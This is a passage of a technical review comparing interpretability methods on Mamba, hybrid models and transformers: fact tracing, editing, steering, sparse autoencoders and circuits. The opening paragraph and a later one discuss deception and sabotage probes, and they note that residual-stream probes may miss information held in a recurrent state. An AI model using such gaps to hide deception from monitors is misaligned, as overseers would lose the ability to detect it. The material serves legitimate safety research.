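A quirky model gives false answers in response to one keyword, which is an easy and artificial case of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Probes matched to a particular type of deception outperformed a single general probe. Good results with Alice and Bob are therefore weak evidence that probes can detect other kinds of falsehood, in either architecture.

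### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sharma and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, on Mamba-2.8B. They ran the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" and saved the activations. They then replaced Jordan with Pelé, so that the model answered "soccer", and in a third run restored one saved activation from the first. The indirect effect measures how much of the original answer this brings back:

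$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{swapped}}}$$

If the probability of "basketball" is 0.80 in the original run, 0.05 after the swap and 0.50 after the restoration, the indirect effect is 0.6.

Across 400 facts, restoring the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in the early to middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. The late effect is unsurprising because restoring a vector near the output restores most of the computation. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in GPT models. The boundary between the early and late effects was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of similar size. In Mamba, only the subject position mattered much up to layer 46 of 64, and after that the answer depended on the last position.

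Causal tracing can find the layer and token at which Mamba recalls a fact, but it separates the roles of individual components less clearly than in Pythia, a transformer. In Pythia, the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject position but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they supply the fact. No part of a Mamba block showed this pattern. The output of the state update mattered mostly at the end of the prompt, like attention in a transformer, while the block's final output mattered in both places.

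### Rewriting a fact

Rank-one model editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. In a transformer, the key is the input to the second matrix of a feed-forward layer at the end of the subject's name. To make the model name England as the country of which Emmanuel Macron is president, ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that leads to this answer. It then changes the matrix so that Macron's key $k_*$ returns it. The simplest change that does this is

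$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\mathsf T}}{k_*^{\mathsf T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $W + \Delta$ by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, and multiplying it by any key at right angles to $k_*$ gives the same value as before. Real keys overlap, so ROME uses a weighted version of this update to limit the damage to other facts.

Mamba has no feed-forward layers, so Sharma and colleagues had to find another matrix to edit. In each block, they tried the matrix that feeds the convolution and state update, the one that feeds the gate, and the output projection. They tested the edits on 2,000 false facts and combined three measures: whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether the edit carried over to paraphrases, and whether it left answers about similar subjects unchanged. The first measure is lenient because the new answer need not be the model's top choice.

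Edits to all three matrices scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the output projection worked best. Causal tracing had made the gate matrix look promising because its effects were concentrated at the subject's name, but edits to it failed abruptly in some middle layers. Sharma and colleagues cite a similar finding for transformers, where the places that tracing picks out are not always the best ones to edit.

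The study describes Mamba's results as similar to Pythia's, but gives both models' scores only as curves over the layers. It shows that single facts can be edited in both architectures at this size, but does not establish which is easier to edit.

Sharma and colleagues also tested how simply the model gets from a subject to an answer. For each of 26 relations, such as a country's capital, they used five examples to build a linear approximation of the rest of the network:

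$$F(s) \approx \beta J s + b$$

Here $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer, $J$ is the average derivative of the output with respect to $s$, $\beta$ is a scaling factor and $b$ is an offset. The approximation matched the model's answer more than half the time for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models it failed for relations with many possible answers.

### Cutting links between tokens

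In a transformer, attention knockout blocks the link between two tokens by setting one attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues first tried the equivalent in Mamba by subtracting the earlier token's contribution from the output of the state update. The model could often still use information from that token, because the convolution had already passed some of it to the next three positions. The SiLU activation makes it hard to calculate how much was passed on.

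Sharma and colleagues settled for a coarser intervention. At a chosen token, they replaced the input to the convolution with its average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This stops those layers from passing information about the token to any later position. Blocking the subject's tokens hurt recall in the early layers, where the model combines the parts of the name, and again in layers 43 to 48, where it seems to pass the fact to later positions. Blocking the other tokens in the early and middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50%. They concluded that facts move through Mamba much as they do through GPT models, but warned that the intervention also disturbs every token between the blocked one and the last.

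In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) again cut single links between tokens, by setting entries of Mamba's hidden attention matrix to zero in nine layers at a time. They tested Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba on 672 facts. In all of these models, as in GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, cutting the links from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers clearly reduced the probability of the right answer. This confirms the main 2024 finding in more models.

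The importance of other links differed between the architectures. Links to the words that express the relation mattered mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 and in the later layers of the Mamba models. Sharma and colleagues found an early effect in Mamba, but this need not contradict the later one, because they also blocked links among the relation words themselves. Removing the link to the first token also had a strong effect on GPT-2 but not on the Mamba models.

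When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They do not explain why, but the cut may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Their method also leaves the convolution in place, so some information can get past a cut, and a weak effect does not prove that a link is unimportant.

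### Why so much transferred

CAA, the tuned lens, the probes and the causal tracing that located facts by layer and token all operate on the residual stream. They can therefore succeed without involving the recurrent computation that distinguishes these models from transformers. Working inside the recurrent layers was harder. The knockout method had to be redesigned, the parts of a block did not split functions the way a transformer's layers do, and nobody had yet measured state steering precisely.

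Sharma and colleagues suggest that the task itself may explain the similarities. A model that reads from left to right can identify a subject only at the end of its name, which is also the first point where facts about the subject become useful. Any such model may therefore tend to recall facts there, whatever its architecture. They expected future architectures to show the same pattern. The results of Endy and colleagues for links from the subject fit this prediction, but the differences in the other links suggest that it doesn't cover the whole process of producing the answer.

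### Steering at larger sizes

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) measures steering in the recurrent state and in the residual stream separately. It tests three generations of Mamba, as well as Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid of Mamba, attention and expert layers with 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters active. Researchers can also steer such a hybrid through its experts, but the paper's edits do not target the router.

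Their method finds a direction for each word by averaging how small changes in the state or residual stream affect the model's final vector. To replace one concept with another, it moves the activation $x$ from the old direction $a$ towards the new direction $b$:

$$x' = x + |x^{\mathsf T}a|\,(b - a)$$

The absolute value keeps the push toward the new concept even when $x^{\mathsf T}a$ is negative. In a typical trial, the model would answer "Canada" when asked to name a country, and the edit was meant to put "Brazil" among its five most likely next tokens.

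| Model | Trials | Residual stream only | State only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 446 | 93% | 65% | 96% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 335 | 87% | 77% | 99% |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 728 | 98% | 91% | 93% |
| Nemotron-3.5 30B | 621 | 97% | 79% | 100% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 399 | 75% | no recurrent state | no recurrent state |

Random changes of the same size to the state succeeded in less than 3% of trials, so the direction of the change mattered. The results confirm that state steering works and extend it to a much larger hybrid, but editing only the residual stream was more effective in every recurrent model. The comparison is rough because Wang and Reid did not match the strength of the edits, and in Nemotron they edited the residual stream at 27 blocks but only 12 states.

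Success also depended on the formula. Without the absolute value, state edits worked in 7 of 621 trials on Nemotron, while residual edits still worked in 587. This simpler formula worked in all 399 trials on Pythia, so the table is not evidence that transformers are harder to steer.

Making a model name a concept is easier than making it reason with one. In a second test, the edit replaced an unstated intermediate step, such as Brazil with Mexico, and the model had to give the answer that followed, here Spanish instead of Portuguese. On Nemotron, edits using the formula in the table succeeded in 16 of 90 trials when applied to the residual stream, 5 when applied to the state and 1 when applied to both. On Mamba-3, state edits succeeded in 16 trials, while edits to the residual stream or to both succeeded in none. The models often named the inserted concept instead of answering the question.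 Editing both the residual stream and the state can therefore give more control over a single word but less over the reasoning that uses it.

Wang and Reid also found that looking only at the residual stream misses information. In all six groups of tasks, reading Mamba-2's state recovered unstated intermediate concepts better than applying a tuned lens to the residual stream. Young's *WriteSAE* goes beyond reading the state and edits what single tokens write into it.

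Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "steering" differently, to mean multiplying selected activations by a fixed number to raise benchmark scores. They tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and report their largest gain on an instruction-following test, but in their own comparison of layers, the steered and unsteered models both score 72.5% on that test. The study is weak evidence that recurrent models can be controlled, and it did not test changes to behaviours such as refusal or honesty.

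Almost all the evidence on deception still comes from the quirky models. A short search in October 2026 found no newer deception-probe results on recurrent or hybrid models. *Telling FIBS* (2026) studies probes for sabotage and deception, reading the residual stream at six depths. Such a probe would need little change to work on a hybrid, but it would miss any information that the recurrent state holds and has not yet passed to the residual stream at the tokens the probe reads.

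## Features and circuits in Mamba compared with those in transformers

A probe or steering vector can work on both a transformer and a Mamba model even if the two reach their answers in different ways. If the two models also learn the same features and circuits, researchers can apply their knowledge of transformers to Mamba, as well as their tools. The universality hypothesis is that different networks converge on similar features and circuits.

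Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, tested this idea on Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M. The models suit the comparison because they have the same tokenizer, training text and residual stream width (768). Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

### Matching features between the models

Pythia's neurons have no clear counterpart in Mamba, so Wang and colleagues compared SAE features instead. They trained an SAE on the residual stream after every layer of both models, with 24,576 features each. They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly every feature fired on each token. For each Pythia feature $i$, they searched all layers of Mamba for the feature $j$ with the most similar record:

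$$\rho_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}}, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

A correlation of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together across the text.

The best matches had an average correlation of 0.681. More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match above 0.7, and more than a quarter had one above 0.95. These figures need a baseline, because the highest of almost 600,000 correlations will be well above zero even if the features are unrelated. Wang and colleagues used one baseline for chance and two for the best result they could expect.

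| What they compared with Pythia's features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A random SAE with as many features as Mamba's and the same sparsity | under 0.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.681 |
| Pythia-160M, trained again from another random seed | 0.725 |
| The same Pythia-160M, with SAEs trained from another seed | 0.806 |

Training SAEs twice on the same model gives somewhat different features, so even those two sets have an average match score of only 0.806. Comparing the original Pythia with a retrained one lowers the score by 0.081, and comparing it with Mamba instead lowers it by another 0.044. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, because its 24 SAEs offer twice as many candidates for a match as the retrained Pythia's 12. For more than 60% of the features, the match in Mamba was within 0.05 of the match in the retrained Pythia. Individual neurons matched much less well, with an average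 of 0.291.

Matching features also tend to occur at the same relative depth. A feature in Pythia's layer 4 usually matches one around Mamba's layer 8.

Correlations varied widely between kinds of features. In the 2024 preprint of *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each feature was. Features with correlations close to 1 were mostly very simple and fired on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Two models that share a tokenizer and training text would almost inevitably learn these. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the matched features in the two models responded to the same theme but fired most strongly on different examples. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

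Complex features also matched less well between the two Pythia models, so the change of architecture is not the main reason for their lower scores. But a feature for something like deception would be complex, so the high average is weak evidence that such a feature would match well.

Correlation also measures only whether two features fire together, and the models could use them differently. Wang and colleagues add that SAEs recover only some of a model's features, and that the ones they miss may differ more between architectures. They repeated the matching with RWKV-169M, where the scores were slightly lower, and with larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They report that their conclusions held.

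### How Mamba continues a repeated pattern

An induction circuit continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. After "red fox ran and red", it predicts "fox". In transformers, two attention heads in different layers usually do this. At "fox", a previous-token head copies information about "red" into the vector for "fox". At the second "red", an induction head attends to "fox", because it came after the first "red", and copies it to the output.

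Mamba can continue such patterns too, though it has no attention heads. To find out how, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which replaces an activation but lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes. They tested Mamba on random sequences of the form A B … A, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart, and measured how much each replacement lowered the logit of B.

They first replaced the recurrent state just before the second A, one layer at a time. Replacing it in layer 17 lowered the logit by 8.1 to 10.2, while replacing it in any other layer lowered the logit by at most 2.2. They then replaced individual tokens' inputs to layer 17's state update. Replacing the input at B changed the logit by at most 0.01, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. Replacing either A's or B's contribution to the layer's short convolution at that token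 also lowered the logit by at least 8.

On the example sentence, layer 17 would work like this:

1. At "red", there is nothing to link yet.
2. At "fox", the convolution covers both "red" and "fox". The layer could store the link between them now, but the patching results show that it does not rely on this step.
3. At "ran", the convolution covers "red", "fox" and "ran". The layer now writes the link from "red" to "fox" into its state.
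4. At "and", the state carries the link forward.
5. At the second "red", the layer looks up "red" in its state and retrieves "fox".

Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif, because information about a token enters the state one token late. Nothing in Mamba's design requires this delay, so they do not know why it occurs.

They conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This is fair as a general description, because both models link neighbouring tokens, store the link and look it up later. However, they did not measure how similar the circuits are, and the differences matter for interventions. For example, a researcher who patches the state update at "fox" would see no effect and might conclude that the layer had not stored the word.

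### Tracking names in Mamba-370M

The same delay appears in a larger model and a harder task. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied prompts about three friends. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and a second sentence breaks off after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to". The right answer is "Lucas", the only friend not named in the second sentence. Earlier research on GPT-2 small had traced a two-name version of the task to a group of attention heads, some of which move names to the output while others inhibit the wrong name.

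Mamba-370M has 48 layers and gets about 96% of these prompts right. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used several methods to find out which layers matter:

- They replaced each layer's input with the input from a prompt in which one name was different. The output changed most for layers 0 and 39.
- They set each layer's output to zero. Layers 0 and 39 again proved essential.
- They stopped all layers from passing information specific to the prompt between tokens, then restored the most useful layer, one after another, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 always came first, and every final set contained layers 39 and 15. In 82% of cases layer 0 was not in the set, which suggests that it mostly processes each token separately.

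Layer 39 is therefore a bottleneck for this task. Its convolution moves each name one position forward before the state update. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso confirmed this by patching the convolution's parts separately. At the token after a name, the large effect came from the part that brings in the previous token.

They could also use this knowledge to change the answer. For each name and position, they averaged the inputs to layer 39's state update at the token after the name. To exchange one name for another, they subtracted the old name's average and added the new one's:

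$$x' = x - \bar{x}_{\text{old}} + \bar{x}_{\text{new}}$$

In more than 95% of cases, the logits shifted to the intended name. This suggests that the layer represents names as directions that add together. Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much less well for names in the second sentence, where each name occurs for the second time. The convolution cannot distinguish first mentions from repeated ones. It reaches back only two tokens because one of its four weights is always zero, probably due to a bug in Mamba's training code. An earlier layer must therefore mark the repeated names, but the study does not establish how.

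Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also tried two automatic methods for finding circuits. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between layers matters, and ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery) removes connections one at a time to measure their effect. They ran one method after the other and found a circuit that got 88% of new prompts right. They also found the shift in layer 39 again.

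The tools thus find connections in Mamba but do not explain them. In a version of the circuit that also tracks token positions, more than half of the layers from 0 to 40 still receive all five names directly from the input. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call their account of the circuit partial. They do not establish what information the layers before 39 move between tokens or how the layers after 39 turn the result into an answer. A layer is also a much larger unit than an attention head, so Mamba's circuit may not be simpler than GPT-2's even though it has a single bottleneck layer.

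### Where different designs store a link

Pretrained models differ in many ways besides architecture, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of seven designs from scratch on the same data. The task was associative recall, in which the model sees a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and has to give the matching value. For example, given "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the correct answer is 3. The experiments used lists of 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens.

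Arora and colleagues tested where a model stores the link between C and 3. They changed the first C to another token, so that the model could no longer answer, then restored the original vector at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring it at the value (3) brings the answer back, the first layer has stored information about the key there, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If only restoring it at the query (the final C) works, the first layer has already retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the right answer, in percent, for models of width 256.

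| Design | Unchanged | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

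Based, which alternates short convolutions with linear attention, solves the task almost perfectly and stores the link in the same place as attention does. Mamba and DeltaNet are nearly as accurate but retrieve the answer within one layer. BaseConv and H3 barely learn the task.

The contrast with attention is smaller when we look inside Mamba's layers. In nine of the ten Mamba models that learned the task to a useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the next key. In the example, the layer links C and 3 at the token F, one position after the value. The same off-by-one motif appears in Mamba-130M, which differs from these models in both size and training data. Because the layer stores the link first and looks it up later, Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba also performs induction, but within a single layer.

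Mamba could not learn the task without its convolution, or with one that covered only the current token. Performance jumped once the convolution covered two tokens. A convolution that short cannot reach from F back to C, so Mamba seems able to work without the delay, although it tends to use the delay when the convolution is longer.

Related words in ordinary language are often not next to each other, so Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, in which an artificial grammar generates the text and the distance between key and value varies. The task resembles answering "John" after "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by". Mamba matched or beat every other design at every width, while still retrieving the answer within one layer. Without its convolution, Mamba still learned this task and reached 93.4% at width 256, more than Based (92.2%). But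 it then mostly stored the link between key and value at the value, as attention does.

Models that are equally accurate can use different mechanisms. On treecall, a transformer and a standard Mamba can do equally well, yet the same patch at the value changes the answer in one and hardly affects the other. The mechanism also cannot be predicted from whether a model is a transformer or a state space model, because Based shares its mechanism with attention, and Mamba's depends on a small convolution and on the task. However, each of these models learned only one artificial task. A language model may use several mechanisms at once, and a hybrid may leave much of the retrieval to its attention layers.

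### A newer comparison with unequal dictionaries

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, compared SAE features from Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They took one layer from the middle of each model and measured how often two features fire on the same tokens:

$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both features fire}}{\text{tokens on which at least one fires}}$$

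A Mamba feature counted as aligned if its best match in Pythia scored above 0.35. By this standard, 12,285 of Mamba's 12,288 features (99.98%) have a counterpart in Pythia.

Nagaraj and colleagues also report that Mamba groups some concepts differently from Pythia. One Mamba feature fires on slashes in web addresses, on the hyphen in "K-12" and on capital letters in a Spanish film title. Its closest match in Pythia fires only on the line break after a time of day in tables. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details, while attention allows separate features. They present this as a hypothesis, and the example is a single pair of features.

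The SAEs could explain the difference. Pythia's came from a public library and has 32,768 features for 512 dimensions, or 64 per dimension. Nagaraj and colleagues trained Mamba's themselves, with 12,288 features for 768 dimensions, or 16 per dimension. An SAE with fewer features per dimension may combine unrelated patterns in one feature, whatever the architecture. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the combined patterns are too orderly for the SAE's size to be the only cause. A direct test would be to train a larger SAE on Mamba and see whether the mixed feature splits up.

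The unequal sizes also affect the similarity result, because a larger Pythia dictionary gives every Mamba feature more chances of a match. The threshold of 0.35 is a bigger problem, because two features that each fire on 100 tokens can reach it by sharing only about 52 of them. Two unrelated features that each fire at random on 52% of tokens would also reach it. SAE features should fire much less often than that, but the study counts even the weakest activation and has no random baseline. The best match for any feature reached only 0.41, although features for single punctuation marks should overlap almost completely.

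Wang and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of similarity because they used equal dictionaries, trained both sets of SAEs themselves, covered every layer and compared the results with chance and with retrained models. Their SAEs also show no general sign of a Mamba bottleneck, though a few features could still have been merged. Both studies examined the residual stream. Training SAEs on the recurrent state itself would be a better way to look for effects of its limited size.

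### Differences among transformers

If retraining a transformer changes its features more than switching to Mamba does, then differences between types of attention deserve the same scrutiny. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares standard multi-head attention, in which each head has its own keys and values, with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Most large models now use grouped-query attention to save memory.

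Venkatesh tested three Pythia models with multi-head attention and three Qwen2.5 models with grouped-query attention. The tasks were indirect object identification, continuing a repeated pattern, and recalling facts. He removed heads in order of importance and counted how many he had to remove to eliminate 80% of a model's performance. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in few heads. The table includes only facts that all models of the same family can recall.

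| Model | Query heads lost per removal | Names | Repeated patterns | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 5 | cannot do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh concludes that attention type is a better predictor than model size of how concentrated a circuit is, and that large models with grouped-query attention may be easier to study than people assume.

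However, these counts are not directly comparable, because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B disables seven query heads, while a removal in Pythia disables one. The name task requires disabling six or seven query heads in Qwen2.5 and two to five in Pythia. For repeated patterns, the six removals in Qwen2.5-7B can disable up to 42 query heads, compared with 28 in Pythia-6.9B. Only the gap for facts remains large, and it depends on which facts are tested. When Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B on all the facts it answered correctly, including harder ones, four removals were enough instead of 93.

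A low count may also have a simpler explanation than a concentrated circuit. In both larger Qwen2.5 models, the same shared keys and values in the first layer are critical for both names and facts. Almost any task may need what they do, so removing them might damage the model generally. Venkatesh found that removing heads from other layers did little harm. This shows that the first layer matters more than the others, but not that it contains a circuit for these tasks. Measuring how well the model predicts ordinary text after the removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

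Venkatesh also reports a sudden change with size in Qwen2.5. Removing all the first layer's heads reduces accuracy on facts by 36.4% in the 0.5B model, 97.2% in the 1.5B model and 92.8% in the 7B model. Three sizes are too few to establish a sharp transition. The paper is also inconsistent about how many removals the smallest model needs, giving eight in the text but only one in the results table.

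Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in training data, tokenizer and training method as well as attention. Venkatesh also prompted them for the facts differently, giving Pythia sentences to complete and asking Qwen2.5 questions. He acknowledges that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

The concentration might instead be typical of Qwen models. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes all relied on a few attention heads. In other families, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread over many components. If any of these other families also use grouped-query attention, as recent models probably do, sharing keys and values cannot be the whole explanation.

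Two transformers that solve the same task can therefore differ in where the computation happens, as can Mamba and a transformer. We don't yet know whether transformers differ from each other as much as they differ from Mamba, because none of these studies applied the same circuit measure to both kinds of model at matched size and training.

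## Reading and editing the compressed recurrent state

Most of the tools and comparisons so far have worked on the residual stream, but Young's WriteSAE works on the recurrent state. It is a sparse autoencoder for the Gated DeltaNet layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid model. Each feature has the same shape as the update that a single token makes to the state, so a researcher can replace one update with one feature and measure what changes.

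### The gated delta rule

At each token, a Gated DeltaNet head computes a key $k_t$ of length 1 and a value $v_t$, and updates its state matrix $S$ by

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\mathsf T})\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\mathsf T}$$

The forget gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the whole state. The part in brackets removes a share $\beta_t$ of what the state already returns for the current key. The last term adds the new key and value with the same strength $\beta_t$. To read the state, the head multiplies it by a query, $o_t = S_t^{\mathsf T} q_t$.

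Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, write the same rule in a form that shows its purpose more directly:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t\,(v_t - \alpha_t S_{t-1}^{\mathsf T} k_t)^{\mathsf T}$$

The head looks up the old value for the key and writes only the difference between it and the new one.

Suppose a head stores two key-value pairs whose unit-length keys have a dot product of $k_1 \cdot k_2 = 0.3$. Under plain linear attention without gates, the state is $k_1v_1^{\mathsf T} + k_2v_2^{\mathsf T}$. Reading it with $k_1$ gives $v_1 + 0.3v_2$, and reading it with $k_2$ gives $v_2 + 0.3v_1$, so each read includes 30% of the other value.

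Under the delta rule with both gates at 1, the state already returns $0.3v_1$ for $k_2$ when the second pair arrives, so the head writes $k_2(v_2 - 0.3v_1)^{\mathsf T}$. Reading with $k_2$ now returns exactly $v_2$. But reading with $k_1$ returns $0.91v_1 + 0.3v_2$, which still contains part of the second value and has lost some of the first. The rule corrects the newest pair, but later writes can still change what older keys return. It helps most when a key repeats, because it replaces the old value, whereas plain addition would return the sum of the old and new values.

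What a token changes therefore depends on what the state held before, and later tokens change what an earlier key returns.

### A dictionary of single writes

The term $k_tv_t^{\mathsf T}$ is a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same vector. In Qwen3.5-0.8B it is 128 by 128, and the 256 numbers in the key and value determine all 16,384 entries.

A researcher can train an ordinary SAE on the state by flattening the matrix into one long vector. Each of the SAE's features, or atoms, then has 16,384 free parameters and may mix parts of many tokens' writes. Young instead required every atom to be a rank-one matrix $w_iv_i^{\mathsf T}$, where $w_i$ corresponds to a key and $v_i$ to a value, so that one atom can represent one write.

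Young trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 atoms for each head in layers 1, 9 and 17, using the states from 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Each dictionary had to rebuild a state from at most 32 atoms. Some atoms have recognisable triggers. In head 4 of layer 9, one fires on punctuation next to list numbers and another on pieces of a newly introduced proper name.

### The replacement test

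To test whether an atom can substitute for the model's own write, Young ran the model up to a token where an atom was active and replaced that token's write $\beta_tk_tv_t^{\mathsf T}$ with the most active atom, scaled by its coefficient. Young left the erasing part of the update in place and let the model continue as usual. For comparison, Young deleted the write without replacing it in one run and inserted a random atom with the same coefficient in another.

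The table gives the median Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the changed and original predictions for the next token. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

| Model and layer | Positions | Atom inserted | Write deleted | Random atom | Atom better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
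| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |
| Mamba-2-370M, layer 24 | 2,500 | 0.97 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 88.1% |

The atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5. These results come from head 4 in each layer, which Young chose because its atoms in layer 9 separated most clearly into those that resemble the model's writes and those that do not. The choice of head made little difference in layer 9, where the 15 heads with active atoms averaged 89.3% and the lowest reached 82.6%. For Mamba-2, Young gave the atoms the form that the study assigns to that model's updates.

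However, doing better than deletion is a weak test. Inserting the atom reduced the median disturbance by 63% compared with deletion in layer 9, but by only 27% and 29% in layers 1 and 17. The atom captures part of what the write contributed, but most of the damage remains in two of the three layers. Young also reports medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms and 0.40 for all positions in layer 9, but doesn't explain why they differ by roughly three orders of magnitude. The ranking of the three conditions is therefore better established than the size of the effects.

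Rank-one training may not be necessary either. Young also trained a flat SAE and took the best rank-one approximation of each atom afterwards. On layer 9 of Qwen3.5, these approximations did better than deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE. On Mamba-2, however, WriteSAE did better than deletion at 82.9% of positions, compared with 76.3% for the approximations.

### Predicting the effect on a token

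If someone adds a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of an atom to the state at token $t_0$, how much will the logit of a particular next token change at a later position $t$? Young's answer has three factors besides the size of the edit:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \varepsilon\, G\,(w_i \cdot q_t)\,(v_i \cdot u), \qquad G \approx \alpha_{t_0+1}\,\alpha_{t_0+2}\cdots\alpha_t$$

$G$ measures how much of the edit remains after forgetting. The next factor measures how well the later query matches the atom's key side, and the last measures how far the atom's value side points towards $u$, the token's row in the output matrix.

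If the forget gate is 0.95 at every step, $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, of the edit remains after 20 tokens. With $\varepsilon = 1$, a query match of 0.8 and an output match of 3, the logit rises by $0.36 \times 0.8 \times 3$, or about 0.86. After 100 tokens, only 0.6% of the edit remains, and the logit rises by 0.014. An edit therefore has a limited range unless the forget gates stay very close to 1. Das and Zhu argue in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models* that the learned decay values of state space models collapse into a narrow range, which biases the models towards recent text. They propose fixing one state dimension as a perfect long-term memory.

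The formula leaves out the erasing step, so it works best when later keys hardly overlap with the atom's key side. On layer 9 of Qwen3.5, it matched the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. In the appendix, Young estimates $G$ from the measured changes by least squares, because the layers above also transform the edit. The 0.98 therefore partly measures fit, although Young says the formula has no fitted parameters. It also applies to the tokens with the largest changes; for the token ranked 50th, $R^2$ is about 0.05.

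A stricter test is to choose a direction with the formula and then measure its effect. Young did this for 2,000 combinations of atom, token and context. The formula correctly predicted whether the logit would rise or fall 84.6% of the time, but it predicted the size of the change poorly, with a correlation of only 0.16 between predicted and measured values.

### Edits during generation

Deleting one atom's contribution at 150 positions where it fired lowered the probability of the token it affected most by a median of about 11%. Inserting the atom at positions where it did not normally fire had no significant effect. Whether an edit to the state changes the output therefore depends on the context.

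To push the model towards a chosen word, Young wrote the formula's direction into the state at three consecutive tokens, at three times the size of the model's own writes. For words the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share that appeared in the next 20 tokens rose from 33.3% to 100% over 300 trials. Over all 1,200 trials, which also included frequent, rare and semantically chosen words, the share rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. That is 100 and 300 successes, the same counts as for the mid-ranked words alone, so the edit never worked in the other 900 trials. Doubling the edit's strength lowered the overall rate to 16.7%.

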